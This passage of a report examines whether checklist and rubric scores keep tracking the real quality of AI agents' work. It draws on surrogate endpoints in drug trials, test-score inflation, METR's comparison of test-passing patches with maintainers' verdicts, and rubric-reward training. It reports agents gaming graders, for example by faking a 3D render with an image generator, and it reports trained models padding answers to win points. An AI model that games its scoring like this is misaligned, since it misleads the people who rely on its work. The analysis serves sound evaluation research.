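The second line means that once you know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing the treatment doesn't help you predict the outcome any better. This did not hold in CAST, where having few irregular beats suggested a low risk of death unless encainide was suppressing them.

For the heat pump reports, Z is the agent version, S is the checklist score and T is the expert rating. Reports that score 85% should then get the same average rating whichever version wrote them. The manager can check this by adding the version to the regression of ratings on scores:

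rating = a + b × score + c × version + error

Here the version is 0 for the old agent and 1 for the new one. Prentice's second condition requires c to be zero. In the earlier example where padding added 15 points to every score without changing quality, c would be −10.5.

However, a value of c that doesn't differ significantly from zero is weak evidence. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, uses a common version of the criteria, which requires the treatment's effect on the outcome to become statistically insignificant after adjusting for the surrogate. A small study can meet that condition because it has too little data to detect the remaining effect. The manager should look at the whole interval for c. If it runs from −12 to 8, the new agent's reports could be much worse than the old agent's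 at the same score. The *CONSORT-Surrogate* reporting guideline (2024) calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

### Patients and trials can give opposite answers

A later approach uses many trials instead of one. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, separate two questions that Prentice's criteria combine. Slides from EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the drug industry, lay out the method in two stages. The first measures how closely surrogate and outcome go together in individual patients. It also estimates, for each trial i, the treatment's effect on the surrogate (αᵢ) and on the outcome (βᵢ). The second stage fits a line across the trials:

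βᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁αᵢ + error

The R² of this line is the share of the variation in βᵢ that αᵢ accounts for. If R² is close to 1, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on the outcome well.

The two breast cancer examples in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* show how far apart the answers can be:

| Surrogate | True outcome | Association between patients | R² between treatment effects across trials |
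|---|---|---|---|
| Pathological complete response (no cancer found in the tissue removed at surgery) | Event-free survival | Hazard ratio 0.44 | 0.03 (95% interval 0 to 0.25; 12 trials) |
| Disease-free survival | Overall survival | Correlation 0.90 | 0.85 (95% interval 0.67 to 1.00; 8 trials) |

Patients with a complete response had fewer than half as many relapses and similar events over time as those without one. Yet how much a treatment raised the rate of complete responses barely predicted how much it improved event-free survival. Critics noted that the analysis included only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments. Disease-free survival was a far better substitute measure, though it has an advantage because it counts deaths as well as relapses. The 0.85 figure also excludes one outlying trial.

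A surrogate can be associated with survival across patients without influencing it. For example, a patient with a small, slow-growing tumour tends to do well on both measures under any treatment. The surrogate therefore helps predict how that patient will fare. To replace survival in a trial, though, it must predict how much survival will change when a treatment changes the surrogate. Only the association between treatment effects on the two measures is evidence of that. A high R² for this association supports the prediction, but doesn't prove that the surrogate has a causal effect on survival.

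Acting on the surrogate can also hide a real link between it and the outcome. If doctors give more aggressive treatment to patients without a complete response, those patients may catch up, and a drug that produces fewer complete responses can end up with the same survival as one that produces more. The manager would create this problem by having someone rewrite low-scoring reports before the experts read them, so the experts should rate the reports as the agent delivered them.

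A validated surrogate can become a poor predictor when conditions change. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the drop to the growing number of effective treatments available to patients after progression.

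### The same test for agents

To apply the trial-level test to an agent, treat each training run or update as a trial. Score the agent's work and collect blind ratings before and after, on the same tasks, and see whether larger gains in score go with larger gains in quality. In this invented example, six training runs start from the same agent:

| Training run | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
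| Gain in checklist score | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Gain in expert rating | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |

Training raised the rating by 2 points on average. But the slope across runs is −0.4, so each extra point of score went with 0.4 points less quality. A manager who kept run F for its score would gain 1 point of quality instead of the 5 from run B. Within each run, the higher-scoring reports could still be the better ones, just as patients with a complete response lived longer without relapse.

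The R² here is 0.35, which would look like modest support for the checklist if the reader didn't know the slope was negative. The slope should therefore always appear beside R². Six runs are also too few, because chance alone would produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, about one time in five.

It helps to start all the runs from the same agent. If the manager compares each version with its predecessor, ratings of version 2 that happen to be too generous make the gain from version 1 look too large and the gain to version 3 look too small. With a common starting point, an error in the starting agent's ratings shifts all the gains by the same amount and doesn't change the slope.

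### Test-score inflation

Schools are in some ways a closer parallel than drugs, because teachers know what the test rewards and can adapt to it. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) defines score inflation as a rise in scores larger than the improvement in what students have mastered. Researchers usually detect it with an audit test, a second test of roughly the same subject that has few or no consequences attached to the result. If students have become better readers, their scores should rise on both tests.

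In the 1990s Texas used its state test to decide who could graduate from high school and to evaluate teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state results with those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of students. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour. NAEP scores rose by about as much nationwide, so even the smaller gain may have had little to do with the Texas programme. A better underlying model could likewise raise both of an agent's scores, so the equivalent check is to apply the same update without the checklist training.

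Students can improve even when their test scores are inflated. In fourth-grade maths, Texas students gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain, and their scores on the state test rose even more. Kentucky was a worse case. Education Week (2008) reported that fourth-grade reading scores there rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP.

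Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. The state maths test had a correlation of 0.46 with an outside maths test across students, but only 0.02 across school averages. Averaging normally strengthens a correlation, and the correlation between two of the outside tests did rise, from 0.55 across students to 0.78 across schools. One explanation is that schools differed in how much they drilled for the state test, which would distort comparisons between schools more than comparisons between classmates. With only 20 schools, though, the 95% interval around 0.02 runs from about −0.43 to 0.46, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from a sample that didn't represent the state.

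Koretz and Béguin distinguish two ways, short of cheating, in which teaching can inflate scores. Reallocation moves teaching time from untested topics to tested ones. Students get better at the tested topics, but their total score no longer represents the whole subject. Coaching exploits details of the test. One test-preparation book told students to memorise the triangle ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers. In that case, even the score on that one topic is misleading.

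An agent trained on the ten-item checklist could put all its effort into the ten items and neglect the accuracy of its market estimate, which is reallocation. It could also learn that the grader passes any paragraph headed "Main risks", which is coaching. Having experts apply the checklist would expose that kind of coaching but not the reallocation.

Koretz and Béguin suggest building audit questions into the test. Some would cover neglected content, and others would present familiar content in an unfamiliar form. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, in which such questions often worked as expected on tests with known inflation. For the heat pump reports, the manager could ask a second analyst to write a separate checklist and keep it out of training. If the first score rises by 20 points and the second by 5, most of the gain is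 specific to the first checklist, provided the two are about equally hard. Using the same grader for both would be a mistake, because any trick that fools it could raise both scores.

### What a biased measure can still tell you

A gap between two tests doesn't prove inflation, because the tests may cover different skills or students may try less hard on one. The newest comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), allows for random error in both tests. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Since 2015, the correlation between the true gains on the two tests has been about 0.61, or as high as 0.87 if the state results contain more error than the main analysis assumes.

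NAEP, the audit test, was noisier than the state tests because it tests only a sample of students, while the states test nearly everyone. Since 2015, only 38% of the variation in NAEP's two-year changes has reflected real differences between states. Expert ratings of agents have the same weakness, and a change between two averages is noisier than either average.

Although the state test is biased, a discounted version of its gain estimated a state's true NAEP gain more accurately than NAEP's own observed gain did. Taking the state gain at face value gave a typical error of 0.087 standard deviations, compared with 0.046 for NAEP's observed gain. The discounted version, which counted an extra 0.10 on the state test as only about 0.02 on NAEP, reduced the error to 0.025. Much of this accuracy comes from how little the states differed, since predicting the average NAEP gain for every state would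 have given an error of about 0.032. A manager could discount gains in checklist score in the same way, but only after measuring enough updates to know the size of the discount.

### Where agents differ from patients and schools

In some respects, agents are much easier to study than patients. Two versions of an agent can be given the same report to write as many times as necessary, but a patient can't take both the drug and the placebo under identical conditions. Experts can also rate the reports within days, while CAST had to wait for deaths. However, there is much more room for disagreement about the quality of a report than about whether a patient died.

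The hardest part is getting enough versions. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, gives ten trials as the minimum for a trial-level analysis. It had only two trials, so the researchers grouped the hospitals by region into 28 units. A manager could likewise split each update's results by type of report. But the extra data points would all come from the same few updates, so they would be little help in predicting what a different kind of training would do. Collecting more reports from each version doesn't solve this either.

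Commercial versions also tend to differ in several ways, such as the underlying model, the instructions and the tools. If both score and quality rise, the manager can't tell which change was responsible, and the next update may combine the changes differently. Training runs that vary one thing at a time would be more informative. At the $86 per reading estimated from GDPval, having experts read 40 reports from the starting agent and 40 from each of ten trained versions would cost about $38,000, not including training.

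Few people who delegate work to agents will do this, but drug regulation offers a rule that takes less work. Fleming and DeMets accept surrogates in early trials, which are used to decide whether a drug deserves a larger trial. In the definitive trial, they want the true outcome measured, except in the rare cases where the surrogate has already been rigorously validated. Similarly, a company choosing among agent updates can use the checklist to make a shortlist, then have experts compare the leading candidate with the current version, without knowing which is which, before switching.

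## Does the link weaken as agents become more capable?

Switching to a newer agent can change how well a company's checklist predicts its experts' ratings, even if the company does no training. There are good reasons to expect the link to weaken as agents improve, and some to expect it to strengthen. The most direct evidence comes from software, where METR found that far more AI-written code passed tests than the projects' maintainers would have accepted. It is much less clear whether that gap is growing.

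### How better agents could weaken the link

If a weak agent's heat pump reports score anywhere from 30% to 100%, the manager can use the checklist to separate the poor ones from the rest. Once a strong agent scores 100% every time, the manager can't use the checklist to choose between its drafts, even if an analyst would see large differences. Even when scores are below 100%, more uniform work can lower the correlation between checklist scores and expert ratings, an effect called range restriction.

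Better agents may also fail in different ways. Suppose half of an old agent's reports fail the checklist. Separately, a fifth of its reports make a recommendation that doesn't follow from the figures, which no item covers. A newer agent fails the checklist only 5% of the time but makes the unlisted mistake as often as before. If experts reject a report for either fault, the results are:

| | Old agent | New agent |
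|---|---|---|
| Reports that pass the checklist | 50% | 95% |
| Reports that experts would accept | 40% | 76% |
| Passing reports that experts would reject | 20% | 20% |
| Share of all bad reports that fail the checklist | 83% | 21% |
| Correlation between passing and expert acceptance | 0.82 | 0.41 |

A passing report is as trustworthy as before, but the checklist now catches only one in five bad reports, down from five in six, so it may no longer be worth running. In this example the two faults are unrelated. In practice, the reports that newly pass probably concern harder markets, where other mistakes are more common, so the false acceptance rate could also rise.

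Some faults may become harder to see as agents become more capable. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives the example of an agent that fakes a 3D rendering with an image generator. A client who looks only at the picture might accept it, then discover there is no 3D model to edit. If experts also miss such faults, their ratings rise along with the scores on the acceptance criteria, and the measured link stays strong while the work gets worse.

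### Why the link might hold

An agent that understands why a board wants a market estimate will probably check the figure even if the checklist doesn't require it. Better agents may therefore also improve on qualities the checklist leaves out. If the newer agent in the example had cut its rate of unlisted mistakes from 20% to 5%, the false acceptance rate would have fallen to 5%.

Overall quality has risen. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and has people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best agent in October 2025 managed 2.5%, as judged by a panel of 40 people. IT Brew put the best models at around a fifth a year later, and Anthropic's results from November 2026 give 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Because people judge the whole deliverable, this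 progress can't be limited to the items on a checklist. But the index doesn't compare those judgments with a checklist score, so it can't show whether checklist scores would have kept tracking quality.

Agents have also improved at some kinds of judgment that are hard to write into a rubric. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models chose and interpreted experiments on eight AI research problems while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, TasteVal scores the experiments' results, not experts' opinions of them.

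Agents can also improve unevenly. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. These models would score very well on a rubric about study design, which would not measure how well they choose questions.

### METR's comparison of tests with maintainers

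In March 2026 METR published a much larger study than its earlier review of 18 coding tasks. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. For each issue, an agent writes a patch and automated tests check whether it works. Four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed patches for 95 of the issues, drawn from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The human-written patches in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the earlier study.

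The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The main analysis covers the 265 that had passed the tests and assumes maintainers would reject any patch that failed. This seems reasonable, because they reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue.

For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave a reason, and estimated how far along it was. METR didn't tell them who or what had written it. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

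After this adjustment, maintainer acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test-based score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. These figures imply that about 58% of AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%. The false acceptance rate was therefore around 60%, while the same maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches.

The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large at either end of that range.

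The blinding was imperfect too. Some maintainers may have recognised human patches that were already in their project, which would raise the human baseline and exaggerate the gap. METR told maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, which may have made them more lenient, but this applied to both human and AI patches, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

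Maintainers often saw several patches for the same issue, so they could have become stricter or more lenient with repetition. METR spread these patches over separate waves and found no sign of either. Each later wave was associated with a 1.6 percentage point higher chance of acceptance, with a standard error of 3.7 points.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The gap still matters to anyone who accepts an agent's first attempt because it passed the tests.

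### Is the gap growing?

METR also estimated how quickly the gap changed between older and newer models. The result depends heavily on which patches are included:

| Patches included | Average gap in points (standard error) | Growth in points per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
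| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

In the main analysis, maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test-based score. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20, so the data are barely compatible with no growth in the gap. If the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release, which excludes GPT-5, the estimate falls to 4.1, with an interval from −20 to 28. GPT-5 was one of the later models and had substantially worse code quality than Anthropic's models, so part of the apparent trend may be a difference between the two companies' models.

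The gap shrank in scikit-learn, though that estimate could also be due to chance. It differs from the Sphinx estimate by 33.5 points a year, which is more than chance would easily explain. A single trend for "software" may therefore hide real differences between projects. METR calls the overall trend only suggestive, which seems right.

Even a well-measured increase in the gap between pass rate and acceptance rate wouldn't prove that the link had weakened. Suppose maintainers always accept 40% of the patches that pass and none that fail. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 70%, the acceptance rate rises from 16% to 28% and the gap grows from 24 points to 42, even though a passing patch is as likely to be acceptable as before.

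METR's averages roughly fit this pattern. The adjusted and unadjusted trends together imply that the pass rate rose by about 28 percentage points a year and unadjusted acceptance by about 12.5. That is roughly 45 more acceptable patches for every 100 more that passed, compared with an average of 39 per 100 over the whole sample. If anything, the false acceptance rate fell slightly. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, and each model had only 30 to 63 passing patches, so small changes are weak evidence. But they suggest that the tests were about as poor a guide to acceptance for the later models as for the earlier ones.

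The reasons for rejection give evidence both for and against a weakening link. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, which the tests don't check. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality. A quality that the acceptance criteria don't cover can therefore lag in one release and catch up in the next.

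The choice of scale affects measured progress in other fields too. On Sherburn's research tasks, the best models' compute efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, much faster than before. Measured by final performance, progress has not sped up, and the doubling time is 14.6 months. Anyone comparing growth in a criterion score with growth in quality should choose the units for both before looking at the data.

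### Evidence from newer agents

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Research on later models shows that high scores still don't guarantee acceptable work, but it uses different tasks and standards, so its results can't directly extend METR's trend.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two ranked highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The test measured how good these models are, not how much models have improved, and a model can fall well short of an employee while being much closer than last year's models were.

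Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose work that no test suite could grade. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

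The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality scored relatively well, at 3 and 2 out of 4. The reviewers' main complaints were unprincipled choices of data and experiments, and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had proposed promising directions, then dropped them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, had nearly all the same problems.

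A test of whether the code ran would have missed all this, as one would expect if failures move to qualities that the criterion omits. However, both papers also broke the conference's technical requirements, and the agents ignored explicit length limits. A simple checklist would have caught these violations, so capable agents evidently still fail on some things that are easy to list.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accepted this risk because they wanted reviewers who had spent months on the same problem. Blind conference reviewers often know much less about it, and when NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A future study could ask another research team to answer the same question and give the reviewers its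 paper and the AI's, unlabelled, though that would be expensive. Even in the existing study, the researchers spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

AI reviewers also checked the agents' drafts. They found many of the problems the experts later raised, and they never accepted a final version. But R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* notes that on one paper the agent's self-review mostly returned a "weak reject", while the expert rejected the work outright. The most lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave it too much weight. A company that lets an agent choose among several graders will probably have the same problem.

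Opinions about the newest models are weaker evidence. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also reports mostly negative user feedback, but people who volunteer feedback aren't a random sample, and nobody compared their views with a score for the same outputs.

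### Newer graders don't always agree better with experts

A company that upgrades its agent may also upgrade its grader, assuming that a more capable model will judge better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

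The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and rated the proposals at least two points apart, and the model has to pick the one that researcher preferred. Researchers from a different discussion pair agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, so the agreement didn't come from discussing the proposals with each other.

This figure applies only to the clearest cases. Before the discussions, and regardless of confidence, researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, little better than chance. They most often disagreed about how well a technique would work or how to weigh importance against novelty and feasibility, but in 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal.

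The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 did best, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, though both are among the strongest models on general agent tests. If all 19 models had guessed at random on 92 independent pairs, the best would still be expected to score about 60%.

Fable 5 probably wasn't just guessing, however. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If both percentages come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than chance. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. For this kind of error, changing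 what the grader sees may help more than switching to a newer model.

In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The benchmark has so few pairs that each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the rerun doesn't show that graders are getting worse. But it gives some reason to doubt that each new model will agree with experts more than the last. Judging research proposals is also unusually subjective, and a newer model may well be better at more objective checks, such as whether a heat pump report names five competitors.

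### How to track the link across releases

Comparing the correlations from two audits doesn't show whether the agent, the grader or the experts changed. The manager can separate these changes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of old outputs that the experts rate and the grader scores again at every audit. Because the outputs stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the grader, and any change in their ratings comes from the experts.

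Suppose the company audits its reports in January and July, with 50 anchor reports each time. It has replaced both its agent and its grader in between. The averages, all out of 100, are:

| | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor reports, checklist score | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| Anchor reports, expert rating | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| Current agent's reports, checklist score | 72 | 88 | +16 |
| Current agent's reports, expert rating | 62 | 64 | +2 |

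The agent's score rose by 16 points and its expert rating by only 2, but the anchors show that the grader became 6 points more generous and the experts 6 points stricter. Correcting for those changes leaves a gain of 10 points in score and 8 in quality, so the new agent is much better than the raw ratings suggest, and score and quality have not seriously decoupled. The more generous grader still makes the 80% bar easier to clear, so the company should either go back to the old grader or raise the bar.

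Some of the same experts should take part in every wave. Otherwise, the drop in the anchor ratings might only mean that the July experts are stricter people. A simple model for the rating that expert j gives output i in wave t is

ratingᵢⱼₜ = qᵢ + sⱼ + dₜ + error

Here q is the quality of the output, s is how generous the expert usually is, and d is the shift in standards that all experts share in that wave. The anchors keep q fixed between waves and the returning experts keep s fixed, which makes it possible to estimate d. If all the experts were new, it would be impossible to separate s from d.

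The anchor set has to be large enough to measure the shift. If each report's average rating has a random error of 10 points in each wave, the average change across 50 anchors has a standard error of √2 × 10/√50, or 2 points, so a drop of 6 points is fairly clear. With 10 anchors, the standard error would be 4.5 points, and the same drop could easily be due to chance. Reading each of the 50 anchors once would cost $4,300 per wave, at the $86 per reading estimated from GDPval.

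Experts shouldn't know which reports are anchors. Returning experts may remember some they rated before, so each should also get anchors that only their colleagues have rated. If ratings change differently for the two kinds of anchor, memory is probably affecting them.

Old work can also go out of date. A market estimate that was accurate in January may be wrong by July, and an expert who marks it down for that hasn't become stricter. The experts should therefore judge each anchor using the information available when the agent wrote it. METR did something similar by showing maintainers each patch in a copy of the project as it stood at the time.

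Stricter standards sometimes reflect a real change in what counts as acceptable work, which shouldn't be subtracted as error. METR points out that maintainers may change what they accept as agents write and review more code. If boards now expect better market reports, a manager should use the January standard to judge whether the agent improved and the July standard to judge whether a report is good enough to send. Reporting both results makes sense.

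The anchors should cover the whole range of quality, because experts may become stricter only about the best work. As agents improve, an anchor set from two years ago will consist mostly of reports nobody would now accept. The manager can add some of each wave's new reports and remove a few old ones, keeping enough overlap to connect one wave with the next.

If the old agent is still available, the manager should also run it on the new tasks and have experts rate both agents' reports together. This compares the agents under the same standards and avoids mistaking easier tasks for a better agent. The old and new graders should both score all the reports, not just the anchors, because a new grader can agree with the old one on every anchor and still be much too generous with a new agent's work.

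An anchor set can't show whether experts have started to miss new kinds of fault, since the old reports don't contain them. To test this, the manager can plant errors, such as a market estimate that doesn't match its cited source, in copies of the new agent's reports and count how many the experts find. If they found eight out of ten in January but find only four out of ten of similar difficulty in July, some of the apparent gain in quality may be due to experts missing more faults.

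## What happens when agents are trained against the criterion?

A new agent can weaken the link between a checklist and quality by accident. Training an agent on its checklist score can weaken it directly, because training reinforces anything that raises the score, including changes that don't improve the work. In several experiments from 2026, language models trained this way kept gaining points after other measures of quality had stalled or fallen. Those measures relied on the judgments of other models, however. The few studies that used human experts found that training helped, although in one of them the researchers had deliberately stopped training before the decline.

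### How a score becomes a training reward

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same request, a grader scores each one against the rubric, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely in future. The algorithm in most of these studies is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If answer i scores Rᵢ, and the scores for that request have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

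Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If an agent writes four heat pump reports that score 60, 70, 70 and 80, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then reinforces whatever distinguishes the report that scored 80 from the one that scored 60, which could be a better forecast or a heading that makes the grader more lenient. If all four reports get the same score, the agent learns nothing from that request.

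Training on rubric scores is popular because it works for tasks that have no single right answer. It can also improve performance on other measures. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early paper on the method, reported gains in medicine and science, including on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs no rubric.

A manager who has the agent write sixteen reports and keeps the highest-scoring one applies a similar pressure, but this doesn't change the agent, so the manager can only choose among the kinds of reports it already writes. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever scored well in each batch, so a trick that first appeared in one report in a thousand can end up in all of them.

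Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured both kinds of pressure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 paper mentioned earlier. They used learned reward models instead of rubrics, and a larger model stood in for the human judge. As they pushed harder, the score they were optimising kept rising, while the larger model's score rose, peaked and fell. Its path closely followed one of two curves:

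choosing the best of n: d(α − βd)

training: d(α − β log d)

The distance d measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α sets how fast quality improves at first, β sets how fast the gain erodes, and each method has its own values of both. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimization lowers quality while the score goes up.

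### Scores that keep rising after quality has peaked

Rubric training with a cheap grader can produce the same rise and fall. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. GPT-4o-mini agreed with their panel of three stronger models on 83% of individual criteria. Every 50 training steps, they also tested the model on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. They describe this as losing a quarter of the gain, although the scores in their table imply about 19%. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of training, so it did not reveal the earlier decline on HealthBench.

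The model still scored much higher on HealthBench at the end of training than before it, so training for too long erased only part of the gain. The rate of undeserved credit grew similarly in versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to very small models.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a steeper decline. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, again with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, both graded the models' answers to new prompts. On the hard part of HealthBench, Claude's score for the 8B model peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score dropped 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%.

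Consistently strict or lenient grading can't explain this, because a constant error would shift a curve without changing its shape. Claude's grading errors might have changed as the answers changed, but late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which suggests a real decline. Every late answer in science also reached the length limit, so part of the steep fall there may reflect answers that were cut off.

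Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random share of each rubric's criteria, usually 30% to 50%, at every training step. All answers to the same request get the same shortened rubric, so their scores stay comparable. The aim is to make any trick that satisfies one criterion a less dependable source of reward. For example, if training drops each criterion independently with probability one half, an answer that leads because of one criterion loses its whole lead half the time, while an answer that leads because of three loses it one time in eight.

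More formally, let f be the share of items that the training drops, wₖ the weight of item k, and δₖ how far a draft is above its group's average on that item. Dropout shrinks every draft's expected lead by the same factor, 1 − f, which GRPO's division by σ largely cancels. What remains is added noise with variance

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

Dropout therefore adds three times as much variance to a three-point lead from one item as to a three-point lead from three one-point items. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout might help, but they don't claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

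Dropping half the criteria raised the 8B model's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores rose less, from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine and from 67.5% to 69.8% in science, so dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. A variant that drops similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick, did slightly better in most comparisons.

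The medical gains may be partly luck, because nearly every result comes from one training run. Yang and colleagues did train the 4B medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. Those runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1% late in training, compared with 23.2% for the run without dropout, so only one of them showed a gain, of three points. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to luck. Even so, a developer who can afford a good reference grader could get a model about as good without dropout by saving copies during training and keeping the one the grader scores highest.

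### A better grader with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical training with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria. The HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level, so by this measure the better grading had solved most of the problem.

The three panel models then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, once using the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Both methods produced a clear majority verdict on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the rubric favoured the trained model while the judges without the rubric favoured the untrained one. The judges' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

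| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

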